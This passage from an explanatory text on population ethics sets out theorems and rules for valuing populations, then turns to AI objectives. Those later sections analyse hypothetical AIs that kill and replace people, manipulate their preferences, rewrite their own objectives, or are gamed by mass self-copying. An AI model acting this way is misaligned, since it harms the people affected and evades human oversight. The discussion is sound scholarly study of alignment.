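Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under f and of 1 or 9 under g, so g is better for him, and the choice doesn't affect Ann. The expected average is still higher under f, because Bob's good result under g comes when Ann also exists and therefore counts for less in the average. The online chapter *Population Ethics* describes variable value theories, which mix the total and average rules. They behave like the total rule for small populations and like the average rule for large ones, so they share the average rule's dependence on unaffected people.

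#### The critical-level rule

Blackorby and colleagues consider the repugnant conclusion unacceptable and recommend a critical level above neutral. With c = 1, no number of people at 0.15 can be better than ten people at 5, since each one lowers the total by 0.85. But creating someone with a life worth living can then make the world worse, even if nobody else is affected. This violates what R. I. Sikora called the Pareto plus principle, which treats every such addition as an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues point out that non-utilitarian rules also face the conflict between this principle and avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

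A positive critical level has an even less attractive consequence. With a critical level of 1, adding one person at −5 changes the sum by −6, while adding ten people at 0.3 changes it by −7. By this rule, it is better to create the one person who suffers terribly than the ten whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. The average rule also leads to it. Starting from ten people at 5, adding one person at −5 gives an average of 4.09, while adding ten people at 1 gives an average of 3. The total rule avoids it because lives above neutral always raise the total and lives below neutral always lower it.

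The critical-level rule also leads to a milder form of the repugnant conclusion. In the first table, a hundred people at 1.5, just above the critical level, beat ten people at 5. Raising c makes this easier to accept, since the hundred lives would have to be better. But *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) notes that a high critical level has drawbacks as well as benefits. If c is 3, creating one person at −5 lowers the total by 8 points, while creating twenty people at 2.5 lowers it by 10, so the sadistic conclusion now applies to people with fairly good lives.

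### Theorems for populations that vary

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed list of people, so it gives no basis for choosing between these rules. Several later theorems do, and most of them lead to the total or critical-level rule, but they make different assumptions about people who might not exist.

#### Ignoring people who are not affected

Blackorby and colleagues rely on an axiom they call extended independence of the utilities of unconcerned individuals. It means that the ranking of two populations doesn't change if we add the same group of people, with the same utilities, to both. They also assume that at least one population has a critical level, so that adding someone at that level leaves it exactly as good as before. From these two assumptions it follows that every population has the same critical level:

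1. Suppose that population P is exactly as good as P plus a person at level c.
2. Add any other population Q to both sides. By independence, Q and P together are exactly as good as Q, P and the extra person.
3. P is now on both sides, so independence allows us to remove it. Q is exactly as good as Q plus a person at level c.

If we add anonymity, continuity and the stronger Pareto principle, the only rules left are those that maximise Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)], where g is a continuous, increasing function. If g is curved, a gain can matter more when it goes to someone badly off. If g is a straight line, this is the critical-level rule, which becomes the total rule when c is 0.

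Independence excludes the average rule, and egalitarians also have reason to reject independence. They may think that how a group should fare depends on how other people are faring, even people our actions don't affect. Blackorby and colleagues obtain a similar result from a weaker axiom that requires independence only from the utilities of the dead. This axiom is harder to reject for anyone who objected to making the choice to have a child depend on archaeological evidence. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* links independence to the sadistic conclusion. A strict way to exclude a weak form of that conclusion is to require that adding a better group of people is always at least as good as adding a worse one, and this requirement has the same effect as independence.

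Gustafsson and colleagues derive independence from two principles about risk. One is statewise dominance: if a policy has a better outcome than another however the coin lands, it is the better policy. The derivation relies mostly on the other principle, which applies only when the same people exist under both policies for each way the coin could land, and when the choice doesn't affect anyone whose existence depends on the coin. By this principle, a policy is at least as good as another if we can relabel heads and tails under it, in the same way for everyone who is sure to exist, so that each of them is at least as well off on either result as under the other policy. In the example of Ann and Bob, swapping heads and tails under g gives Bob 1 and 9 instead of 1 and 7, so g is better.

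To see how independence follows, suppose a ranking on which it is better for a group to have lives of type u than type v if Ann exists, but better for them to have v than u if Leo exists instead. A coin toss decides which of the two exists. One policy gives the group u if Ann exists and v if Leo does, and a second policy does the reverse. The first policy must be better, because its outcome is better however the coin lands. But swapping heads and tails turns the group's lives under one policy into their lives under the other, and the choice of policy doesn't affect Ann or Leo, so the two policies must also be equally good, which contradicts the first conclusion.

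With anonymity, continuity and a weak assumption about critical levels, Gustafsson and colleagues derive the same family of rules as Blackorby and colleagues, but applied to expected values. Their main axiom doesn't require comparing a person's life with that person's non-existence, so people who think such comparisons are meaningless can accept it. It also doesn't directly contradict egalitarians who object to equating the two coin flips in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, because equating them would require relabeling heads and tails for one person and not the other. But the axioms together imply that the flips are equally good, so these egalitarians must still reject at least one axiom.

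The theorem also requires that we can rank any two populations when there is no risk. Some philosophers deny that we can, because they think c has no exact value. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, for example, thirty people at 2 are neither better nor worse than ten at 5. The thirty have the higher total if c is 0 (60 to 50) but the lower total if c is 1 (30 to 40). Gustafsson and colleagues object that without complete rankings we couldn't prefer limiting climate change to letting temperatures rise, since different people would exist in each case. This seems too quick, because ten people at 5 are better than ten different people at 2 whatever c is, so a range of critical levels still allows many comparisons between different people. Their stronger objection is that someone with gaps in their ranking can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they needed to be.

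#### Comparing existence with non-existence

None of these results determines c. Peter Hammond, an economist, tries to obtain the total rule itself by treating non-existence as one of the conditions a person can be in. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, proceeds in three steps:

1. List everyone who could ever live. This list is fixed, so a theorem like Harsanyi's applies and the objective is a sum over everyone on it.
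2. If a person will not exist whichever option we choose, any choice is acceptable on their behalf. Their utility must therefore be the same in every history without them.
3. Subtract this constant from the person's utility function. Everyone who doesn't exist now has a utility of 0, and the sum includes only those who do.

The second step removes merely possible people from the objective. It is plausible on the welfare reading, but it begs the question against a preference utilitarian who wants to count Eli, whose utility differs between histories that don't contain him. Egalitarians will object to the first step, because Hammond assumes that only each person's own chances matter, not whether one person's good luck coincides with another's.

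Hammond's formula has the same form as the classical total rule, but its utilities have a different meaning. A person's utility is whatever we ought to maximise when only that person is affected, and it is zero at the point where it becomes right to bring them into existence. Being glad to be alive does not guarantee a positive utility. Hammond can therefore avoid the repugnant conclusion by setting a demanding threshold, but this gives the same ranking as a critical-level rule with a positive critical level c. Subtracting c from everyone's utility turns the critical-level rule into Hammond's sum and gives a neutral life a utility of −c. Because the rankings are the same, Hammond's rule also implies the sadistic conclusion.

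*Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (Hammond, 1988) suggests a different way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, by recognising that parents have a legitimate interest in the size of their families. This interest may be a good reason not to bring about a huge, poor population, but it doesn't affect the comparison between two finished histories, because both totals already include the parents' utilities.

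Chichilnisky and colleagues reach the total rule by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone on the list. Suppose the list has a hundred names and non-existence counts as 0. If ten people exist at 5, the chooser has a 10% chance of a life at 5, and an expected utility of 0.5. If twenty exist at 2, the chooser has a 20% chance of a life at 2, and an expected utility of 0.4. These expected utilities are the totals, 50 and 40, divided by a hundred. People usually take this thought experiment to support the average rule, because they assume the chooser is certain to exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that humanity's chance of extinction makes the expected number of people finite, which keeps the sum finite even when there is no limit on how many people could live.

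McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, generalise this way of comparing populations and don't require anyone to maximise expected utility. Their axioms imply that ten people at 5 are better than twenty at 2 exactly when a 10% chance of a life at 5 is better for an individual than a 20% chance of a life at 2, with non-existence otherwise. The choice of population rule then comes down to how we treat non-existence within a single person's gamble:

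- If non-existence is equivalent to a neutral life, we get the total rule.
- If it is equivalent to a life at c, we get the critical-level rule.
- If only the quality of the life matters and not the chance of having it, we get a version of the average rule, which divides expected total utility by the expected number of people.
- If non-existence can't be compared with any life, we can rank two options only when they have the same expected number of people.

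The length of the list shouldn't matter, even though with two hundred names the chances fall to 5% and 10%. McCarthy and colleagues therefore assume that mixing the same chance of non-existence into two gambles never changes which is better. They show that a consistent ranking of populations exists only if this assumption holds, so adding any number of people like Eli to the list makes no difference.

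The theorem rests mainly on two other axioms. One makes the value of an option depend only on the gamble each person faces, which egalitarians reject for the same reason as before. The other requires that if everyone in a group faces the same gamble and is sure to get the same result, society should rank the options as an individual would. When applied to non-existence, this second axiom conflicts with Broome's view that living can't be better or worse for someone than never having lived. A follower of Broome could agree that a world containing one tormented person is worse than an empty world, but deny that it is worse for that person. McCarthy and colleagues reply that we can read the "individual" ranking as a ranking of worlds with one person in them. The theorem still holds on this reading, but the ranking may no longer represent what is good for anybody.

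Their approach also shows what it would take to avoid the repugnant conclusion. For a single person, the conclusion is that a guaranteed life barely worth living is better than some small chance of an excellent life. One could avoid this by setting the critical level at or above the welfare of the barely good life. One could also hold that excellent lives are infinitely more valuable, so that no number of barely good lives can outweigh them, though this violates continuity. Or one could treat some of the gambles as incomparable.

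#### Getting the zero from the planner

Rusonik and Gilboa describe a population by how many people are in each position, without identifying individuals. A position could be an income, a state of health or a whole course of life. A planner's ranking of populations must satisfy three axioms. First, it is complete and transitive. Second, adding the same population to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result (the Union axiom). Third, if population K is better than L, then for any populations M and N, M with enough copies of K added is better than N with the same number of copies of L added (the Archimedean axiom). These axioms hold exactly when the planner assigns a number to each position and maximises the sum of these numbers over everyone in the population.

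These numbers cannot be shifted up or down, because their signs have a meaning. A position's number is positive if the planner thinks that adding a person in that position improves the population, and negative if the planner thinks it makes the population worse. The planner's judgements also fix the ratios between the numbers. If ten people in one position are exactly as good as twenty-five in another, the first position's number is 2.5 times the second's. The theorem therefore provides a zero and a common scale, both of which Harsanyi's theorem left open.

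Union plays the same role here as independence did for Blackorby and colleagues. Someone who cares about envy may reject it, or may keep it by including other people's incomes in the description of a position. Keeping it this way requires the planner to rank impossible populations, such as one with two people who each earn half as much as the other. Rusonik and Gilboa consider the Archimedean axiom key to judging where utilitarian reasoning applies. If the planner prefers a living person to a dead one, and a monthly income of $1,100 to one of $1,000, the axiom implies that enough people receiving the extra $100 would make up for a death. Anyone who thinks that no number of small gains can compensate for a death will reject it. Rusonik and Gilboa don't present their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.

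Preference utilitarians face a further difficulty because the numbers come from the planner's opinion of each position, and the people in those positions may see their lives differently. Two planners who disagree about when a life is worth adding will assign different zero points, even if both know everything about what the people themselves prefer.

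## When the objective rewards making people who are easy to satisfy

We can satisfy a preference by changing the world, or we can change the preference so that the world already satisfies it. In May 2007, DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether changing the preference wouldn't be much easier. Wei Dai later applied the question to a superintelligent AI that follows the outcome-population rule, which maximises the total utility of everyone who ever exists. The AI might kill everyone alive and create people whose preferences are easier to satisfy, or it might persuade the living to be content with the world as it is.

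### Replacement and persuasion

Suppose ten people are alive, a neutral life has a utility of 0, and a life in which every preference is satisfied has a utility of 10. If the AI leaves the ten alone, each will reach 6. They badly want to go on living, so if it kills them, each ends up at −4. The land and energy they use could support twenty newcomers who want very little and would each reach 9. The AI could also persuade the ten to want what they already have, which would bring each to 9.

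| Option | The ten | Newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 10 × 6 = 60 | none | 60 |
| Persuade them | 10 × 9 = 90 | none | 90 |
| Replace them | 10 × −4 = −40 | 20 × 9 = 180 | 140 |

The total includes the victims' loss of 100, because they exist in the history in which the AI kills them. But that loss is fixed, and twelve newcomers at 9 each are enough to make up for it. If the resources could support only fourteen newcomers, replacement would give a total of 86 and the AI would choose persuasion.

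The legal philosopher Herbert Hart had raised a similar objection to Peter Singer, who used preference utilitarianism to explain why it is wrong to kill a person who wants to live. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace it couldn't (McMahan 2025, *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally “Replaceable”?*).

Each of the ten has one utility function before persuasion and another afterwards, and the table uses the later one. We could instead weight each function by the number of years the person holds it, but persuasion may still score higher. Suppose the ten are thirty years old and will live to eighty, and their original utility functions assign only 2 to the history in which the AI persuades them. Thirty years at 2 and fifty years at 9 average about 6.4, which is still more than 6.

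Some commenters on Wei Dai's post didn't mind persuasion. One cited the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as you find it, and thought people were probably too hard to persuade for the result to be a disaster. Another replied that the AI would modify us physically instead. A third objected that the AI can't satisfy people by changing their preferences if they prefer to keep the ones they have. That is true of their present preferences, but under the outcome-population rule, frustrating them is one more loss that later satisfaction can outweigh.

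### Copying as a source of weight

Giving everyone equal weight also rewards whoever can make more people. In Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), Dr. Evil learns that his rivals are about to switch on an AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is roughly what humanity would want if it were better informed, with every human counting equally. Dr. Evil plans to scan his brain and make a trillion copies, leaving everyone else with less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but because the copies are nearly identical, a trillion of them compress to little more than the size of one. He gives each copy a unique experience in case the AI counts identical copies as a single person.

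Adding n copies of someone with utility function u adds n × u to the sum, which has the same effect as raising that person's weight from 1 to n + 1. Copying Dr. Evil therefore shifts the objective towards whatever Dr. Evil wants, even if the copies are hard to satisfy and everyone else hates the result.

The story's readers suggested several defences. One was to weight people by their hours of unique experience. If the average person has lived 300,000 hours, eight billion people have 2.4 quadrillion hours together, and a trillion copies with one new hour each hardly matter. But the copies would catch up after running for 2,400 hours, or a hundred days. Another reader suggested giving a second person with the same aim a tenth of the weight, a third person a hundredth, and so on, so that any number of copies together would count for no more than 10/9 of a person. But a billion people who all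 want clean water would also count for no more than 10/9 of a person. A third idea was to count the population at some earlier date, such as the year 2000. But some groups grew faster than others before 2000, and it is hard to say why their gains are legitimate if Dr. Evil's are not.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds that are easy to copy and easy to satisfy. Software minds could multiply as fast as people can build hardware for them, and they might need far fewer resources than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. These minds might want only for at least fourteen stars to exist, or for someone to press a particular red button once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would give such minds everything and let humanity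 perish once it was no longer useful.

Ignoring silly preferences would not solve the problem. Some philosophers exclude the preference of a person who is obsessed with counting blades of grass, but designers could give digital minds ordinary preferences for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Normalisation stops a mind from gaining influence through superhumanly strong preferences, but it doesn't stop minds from being numerous or needing few resources. If the scale covers every conceivable outcome, a mind that wants fourteen stars has the highest possible utility as soon as it exists. If the scale covers only the available options, all of which contain plenty of stars, this mind is indifferent and drops out of the sum, but a mind that wants someone to press the button still counts.

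Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that gives these minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Total wellbeing would be about 99.99% as high as if the minds had everything, though maximising it would still mean giving the minds the last 0.01%. Humans might find the result more than 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The compromise appeals to people who are unsure which moral theory is right, or who have to bargain with those who disagree.

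They also suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If we applied this to the weights, Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would together count as one person, so he would gain nothing by copying himself. But each copy would count for almost nothing, even if it went on to live a long life of its own.

### Giving no credit for new satisfied preferences

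The case for replacement assumes that a new satisfied preference is a gain. Suppose we gave Tom a pill that made him want there to be at least fourteen stars. He would have one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to see how this would do him any good. Fehige argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

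If only frustration matters, the objective is to minimise it. Let bᵢ be the utility person i would have if every one of their preferences were satisfied. We can then write total frustration as

F(h) = Σ (bᵢ − uᵢ(h)), over everyone who exists at some time in h

In the example, every bᵢ is 10. Leaving the ten people alone produces a frustration of 40, while killing them produces 140. Adding contented new people can't reduce that figure, however many there are, so the AI lets the ten live. The Center for Reducing Suffering also notes that antifrustrationism can be consistent with the intuition that premature death leaves people worse off.

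Persuasion is harder to rule out. If we judge the ten by their new preferences, persuading them lowers frustration from 40 to 10, and a drug that removed all their desires would lower it to 0. To prevent this, F must keep counting preferences that people have lost. Antifrustrationism doesn't solve the copying problem either. It gives the AI a reason to stop Dr. Evil from making copies that it would have to disappoint. But once a trillion copies exist, ignoring their wishes frustrates a trillion people, so they still outweigh everyone else.

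#### The empty world

A world with nobody in it contains no frustration, so by this measure it is as good as a world of perfectly satisfied people and better than any world in which someone has even one unfulfilled wish.

That affects what the AI should do about future generations. Suppose the ten people would have thirty descendants, each with a utility of 9. Total frustration would be 70, with 40 from the ten and 30 from their descendants. If the AI prevented them from having children, and the disappointment lowered each person's utility from 6 to 4, total frustration would be 60. The AI would therefore prevent the births. If it couldn't prevent them any other way, and there would be more than a hundred descendants, killing the ten immediately would produce less frustration than letting them have children. The objective no longer rewards replacing people with others who are more contented,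 but it can reward killing people without replacing them.

F is also equivalent to a critical-level rule with the critical level set at perfect satisfaction, so it implies an extreme form of the sadistic conclusion. Creating one person at −10 adds 20 to total frustration, while creating twenty-one people at 9 adds 21, so F ranks the first option higher. An antifrustrationist can reply that creating nobody would be better still, but that option may not be available.

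The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a life can still be worth living and protecting for its good effects on others. This can justify an individual life but not the existence of all beings with preferences, because the frustrations they relieve for one another wouldn't exist in a world without them.

#### Singer's debit view

Singer's answer to Hart resembles Fehige's doctrine. He points out that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On his "debit view", creating a desire enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. But Singer counts pleasure, love and knowledge as good in themselves, so he can say there is a reason to create happy people.

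McMahan argues that this addition fails. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh frustrated desires, the happiness of enough new people can outweigh someone's desire to go on living, so people are still replaceable, though perhaps not one for one. If happiness can't outweigh frustrated desires, it can't make up for the frustrations in a child's own life, so having children is wrong. Singer could try to treat the frustrations of a new person differently from those of someone already alive, but the image of a ledger gives no reason to do so.

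McMahan also thinks thirst is a misleading example. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished conditional desires, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, from categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. The desire for a drink is usually conditional, while the desire to see one's children grow up may be categorical. We begin life with no desires and develop categorical ones only as we mature. If developing and satisfying them did us no good, preferences could never make anyone's life better than neutral.

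This is a serious objection to antifrustrationism as an account of how well a life goes. Fehige's view implies that satisfying preferences can at best bring us to zero frustration. But if we accept McMahan's alternative, satisfying new preferences is a gain, and we face Hart's question again. McMahan adds that new desires improve a person's life only if enough psychological continuity remains between the earlier and later self. This condition would count against persuasion so thorough that it remade the person, but it wouldn't stop the AI from creating contented new people.

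### Which preferences should judge the change

Derek Parfit considered giving priority to global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole. An addict with a guaranteed supply of a drug satisfies a strong desire every day, but may still prefer a life without the addiction. If only global preferences count, an AI can't raise someone's utility just by giving them many small, easily satisfied desires. But the utility functions in the aggregate objective already rank complete histories, and an AI could change those rankings too.

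St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, illustrates the difficulty with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of them and want only to read about science. He is already happy, but the pill would increase his lifetime satisfaction by every measure, including his global preferences. St. Jules argues that if Arneson would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him.

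If Arneson refuses the pill, he neglects no future wishes, because he will have the new preferences only if he takes it. His refusal therefore differs from the common mistake of failing to consider what one will want later, which concerns preferences one will have anyway. St. Jules therefore supports preference-affecting views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating new preferences that will be satisfied.

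A commenter on Wei Dai's post proposed a rule of this kind for an AI. The AI would judge each action by the preferences people have just before it, ignore any change in those preferences, and add a large penalty for deaths. For example, it would decide whether to industrialise a tribe based on the tribe's present preferences. If it went ahead, it would base later decisions on the tribe's new preferences. The ten people in our example rate persuasion at 2 and being left alone at 6, so the AI would leave them alone.

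Another commenter replied with the case of cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. A dying person may want this, so the AI agrees to do it. Once frozen, the person has no current preferences, so the AI can disregard that person. It could even switch off the freezer if somebody else wanted the electricity. The commenter who had proposed the rule conceded that it didn't work in its simple form. We could count the last preferences a person had, but the dead had last preferences too, so we would need a reason to treat the frozen differently.

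Under this rule, the AI could also change people's preferences in small steps, each acceptable to people as they were just before it, until it reached a result they would have rejected at the start. A commenter whose friend had once been addicted to heroin feared that a few rounds of maximising preferences as they changed would leave everyone in a similar state.

### Eight objectives for changing preferences

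*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models these problems mathematically. At each moment, the world is in a state s and the person's mind is in a state θ. The AI takes an action a, and a function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each pair of next states. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores what happens at each step. By changing θ, the AI's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges them.

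In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure +100. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, T steps of exposure total −100 + 100 × (T − 1). This is 0 for two steps, the same as leaving Bob alone, and 100 for three. An AI that maximizes this total will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

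Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the AI can cause a permanent change from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. This holds however large the initial loss is, because small gains at every later step eventually add up to more than the loss.

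They compare this objective with seven others:

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those the person has at that step | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | those the person has at the end | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | those the person has at the start | prevents people from changing their minds, or makes them miserable |
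| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the AI | can't improve on how preferences would have developed, and may still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | those at that step, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | often leaves nothing the AI can do |
| Myopic | present ones, looking only one step ahead | misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | one set that somebody has judged correct | somebody has to choose the set |
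| ParetoUD | all those the person could come to have | often leaves nothing the AI can do |

The initial objective comes close to judging a change by the preferences people had before it. An AI with this objective would protect Bob if it met him before he believed in conspiracies. If it met him afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. The initial objective can also favour changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI guided by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every further step at −10.

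Planning only one step ahead prevents schemes that take longer to work, but it rewards clickbait, which pleases users at once and damages their trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires that a policy be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one for which any alternative that is better by some of those preferences is worse by others. This allows influence that every possible version of the person would accept. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because his original preferences oppose any exposure.

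Doing nothing may be the right answer for conspiracy theories, but it seems too cautious if the same numbers describe an AI introducing Bob to music that he dislikes at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective, because the same numbers can describe both influence we would welcome and influence we would condemn.

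## Counting only those alive when the decision is made

The outcome-population rule rewards replacement because it credits an AI with the satisfaction of whoever it creates. Wei Dai considered removing that credit by counting only the people who exist when the AI decides:

U′(h) = Σ uᵢ(h), over everyone alive at the time of the decision

Killing the ten people and replacing them with contented newcomers now scores −40 instead of 140, because the newcomers aren't alive when the AI decides. Persuading the ten to change their preferences loses too, because only their present preferences count.

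This decision-time rule has a different weakness, because every birth and death changes the list of people it counts. Suppose Ann and Ben own a wild meadow. Plan X keeps it wild for ever, while Plan Y turns it into farmland after fifty years. Ann and Ben care what happens to the meadow after they die, so X gives them a utility of 3 each and Y only 1 each. Fay and Gus, who will be born later whichever plan the AI follows, get nothing from X and 4 each from Y.

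| Alive at the time | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 6 | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Fay | 6 | 6 |
| Ann, Ben, Fay, Gus | 6 | 10 |
| Fay, Gus | 0 | 8 |

The AI first ranks X above Y by 6 to 2 and later ranks Y above X by 8 to 0, although nobody's preferences change and nobody learns anything new. It can still switch because the plans are identical for the first fifty years. Y is ahead once Fay and Gus are both born, even if Ann and Ben are still alive. An objective is time inconsistent if, without any new information, it will later rank another plan above the one it now ranks best.

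### Freezing the list

An AI that can predict its own behaviour will see the switch coming. While only Ann and Ben are alive, it ranks futures by their utilities alone. If it keeps its objective, it will later change to plan Y, which is worth 2 by its current standard. If it rewrites its objective so that nobody but Ann and Ben ever counts, it will stick to plan X, which is worth 6. It therefore rewrites itself to maximise

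U″(h) = Σ uᵢ(h), over everyone alive at T₀

where T₀ is the date of the rewriting. An AI that couldn't rewrite itself would have a reason to make farming the meadow impossible in some other way, or to stop Fay and Gus from being born.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because U′ varies with time and U″ doesn't, so maximising one does not maximise the other. The objection is correct if the AI scores each moment of a history by the utilities of the people alive then and adds up the scores. But that total counts each person's utility once for every moment of their life, which makes it the outcome-population rule with people weighted by how long they live. It therefore again includes the contented newcomers, and killing the original ten early reduces the weight of their objections.

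U″ is stable, but Wei Dai thought a utilitarian should dislike it, because it lets the people alive at one arbitrary moment, T₀, decide the whole future. Someone born a minute later never counts. In the example, Fay and Gus lose 8 so that Ann and Ben can keep 4. Fixing who counts at T₀ also rewards anyone who can create extra people just before then, as Dr. Evil does in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*.

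Hayashi (2016), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, makes a related complaint about collective decisions in general. We can make any series of judgements consistent by applying the first one for ever. Hayashi imagines someone with a cake who wants a double portion today and equal portions on all later days. Sticking to that plan is consistent but arbitrary, because whatever makes today special should make tomorrow special when it arrives. Hayashi also discusses Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who sings all summer and begs an ant for food in winter. A judge who merely enforces what everyone accepted in the summer can give only one reason why the grasshopper should die, which is that "we decided that before."

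Hayashi therefore adds a second requirement, that any principle the first judgement satisfies must also hold for the later ones. U″ fails this requirement because it counts everyone alive on the day of the rewriting but almost none of the people alive a century later.

### Whether the living care enough

Several commenters on Wei Dai's post replied that the living already care about other people, including future ones, so an objective that counts only the living still takes those others into account indirectly. One of them thought that adding anyone else's preferences directly would be as arbitrary as adding those of a machine that wants paperclips.

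We can calculate how much Ann and Ben must care about Fay and Gus for this reply to work. Suppose the 3s and 1s measure only what Ann and Ben want for themselves, and each of them also values a unit of utility for Fay or Gus at k units of their own. Plan X is still worth 6, but plan Y is now worth 2 × (1 + 8k), which is more than 6 if k is above 0.25. In general, the weight of a person who isn't on the list is the sum of the concern that people on the list have for them. If eight billion people each valued an unborn person's utility at a billionth of their own, that person would have a weight of 8. A person off the list has a weight of 0 if nobody cares about them, and a negative weight if they are widely hated.

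#### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal that relies on such concern is CEV, the goal of the AI that Dr. Evil set out to exploit. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that the AI follow the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would want box B if he knew more. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. As first described, the proposal requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It also differs from a simple sum or a majority vote, because a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might block a weak, confused wish of 60%.

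The AI extrapolates the wishes of the people alive when it starts. In 2004, that would have been about six billion people. Yudkowsky expected future people to outnumber them enormously, but thought at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living. Unlike U″, the proposal doesn't permanently fix who counts. The AI first works out what kind of system people would want, and that system could count more beings. For instance, a majority might extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

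Extrapolation is also meant to allow for moral progress. Yudkowsky remarks that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If a version of U″ had been switched on that year and had used people's preferences as they stood, it might have prevented interracial marriage permanently. An AI that correctly predicted how those people would change their minds with more knowledge and reflection might have allowed it. Still, only people alive at the start have any say in whether to count anyone else.

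Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article, defends starting with living humans. If it is right to protect animals or consult the dead, the extrapolated wishes of the living should favour doing so. If it is a mistake, starting with the living avoids making it permanent. The article acknowledges that this reasoning alone would equally justify consulting only the people who build the AI. It avoids that conclusion on political grounds. Living people, unlike the dead, can object to the project, so "everyone alive" is a boundary they could all accept.

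But babies and uncontacted tribes can't object either. Arbital includes them partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes, and the same is true of people who will be born next year. A commenter on the article also doubted that the boundary was obvious. Rich people could argue for weights based on current influence, traditionalists for counting everyone who has ever lived, and people with many children for counting future generations.

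#### A case in which concern runs out

The utilitarian objection is that a person's interests matter even if nobody else cares about them. Yudkowsky describes a case in which only 20% of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The selfish majority would lose nothing under a rule that lets anyone do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, so the majority might support it.

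Suppose ten people are alive. Eight gain 1 each from this freedom, and two are horrified and lose 3 each. A hundred tormented minds then come into existence, each with a utility of −10. The decision-time total is 8 − 6 = 2, so the AI allows it. The outcome-population total is −998. An AI that still followed U′ would reverse its decision once the minds existed and it had to count them, but an AI that had frozen its list of whom to count would not.

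Yudkowsky called such an outcome a real possibility but still declined to prohibit it in advance. Programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would take the decision away from humanity and would probably get some of the rights wrong. One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

Arbital suggests a longer procedure. The AI extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors separately and gives them a yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI starts again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and if they reject the second result, the AI shuts down. Both safeguards might work, but they would protect the tormented minds only if the judge or the contributors happened to care about them.

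### Consistency in groups that don't change

A group can be time inconsistent even if its membership stays the same. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who decide by adding up their utilities. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per day, so a benefit loses half its value to him with each day of delay. Patience's discount factor is 0.8.

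If Constantine and Patience can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If we move both options a day into the future, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. When the day comes, they take the 10 instead. Neither would change plans alone, since Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait. Together they do, because Constantine's weight in the sum shrinks faster than Patience's as the benefits move further into the future. For benefits ten days away, Patience has about 110 times as much weight as Constantine.

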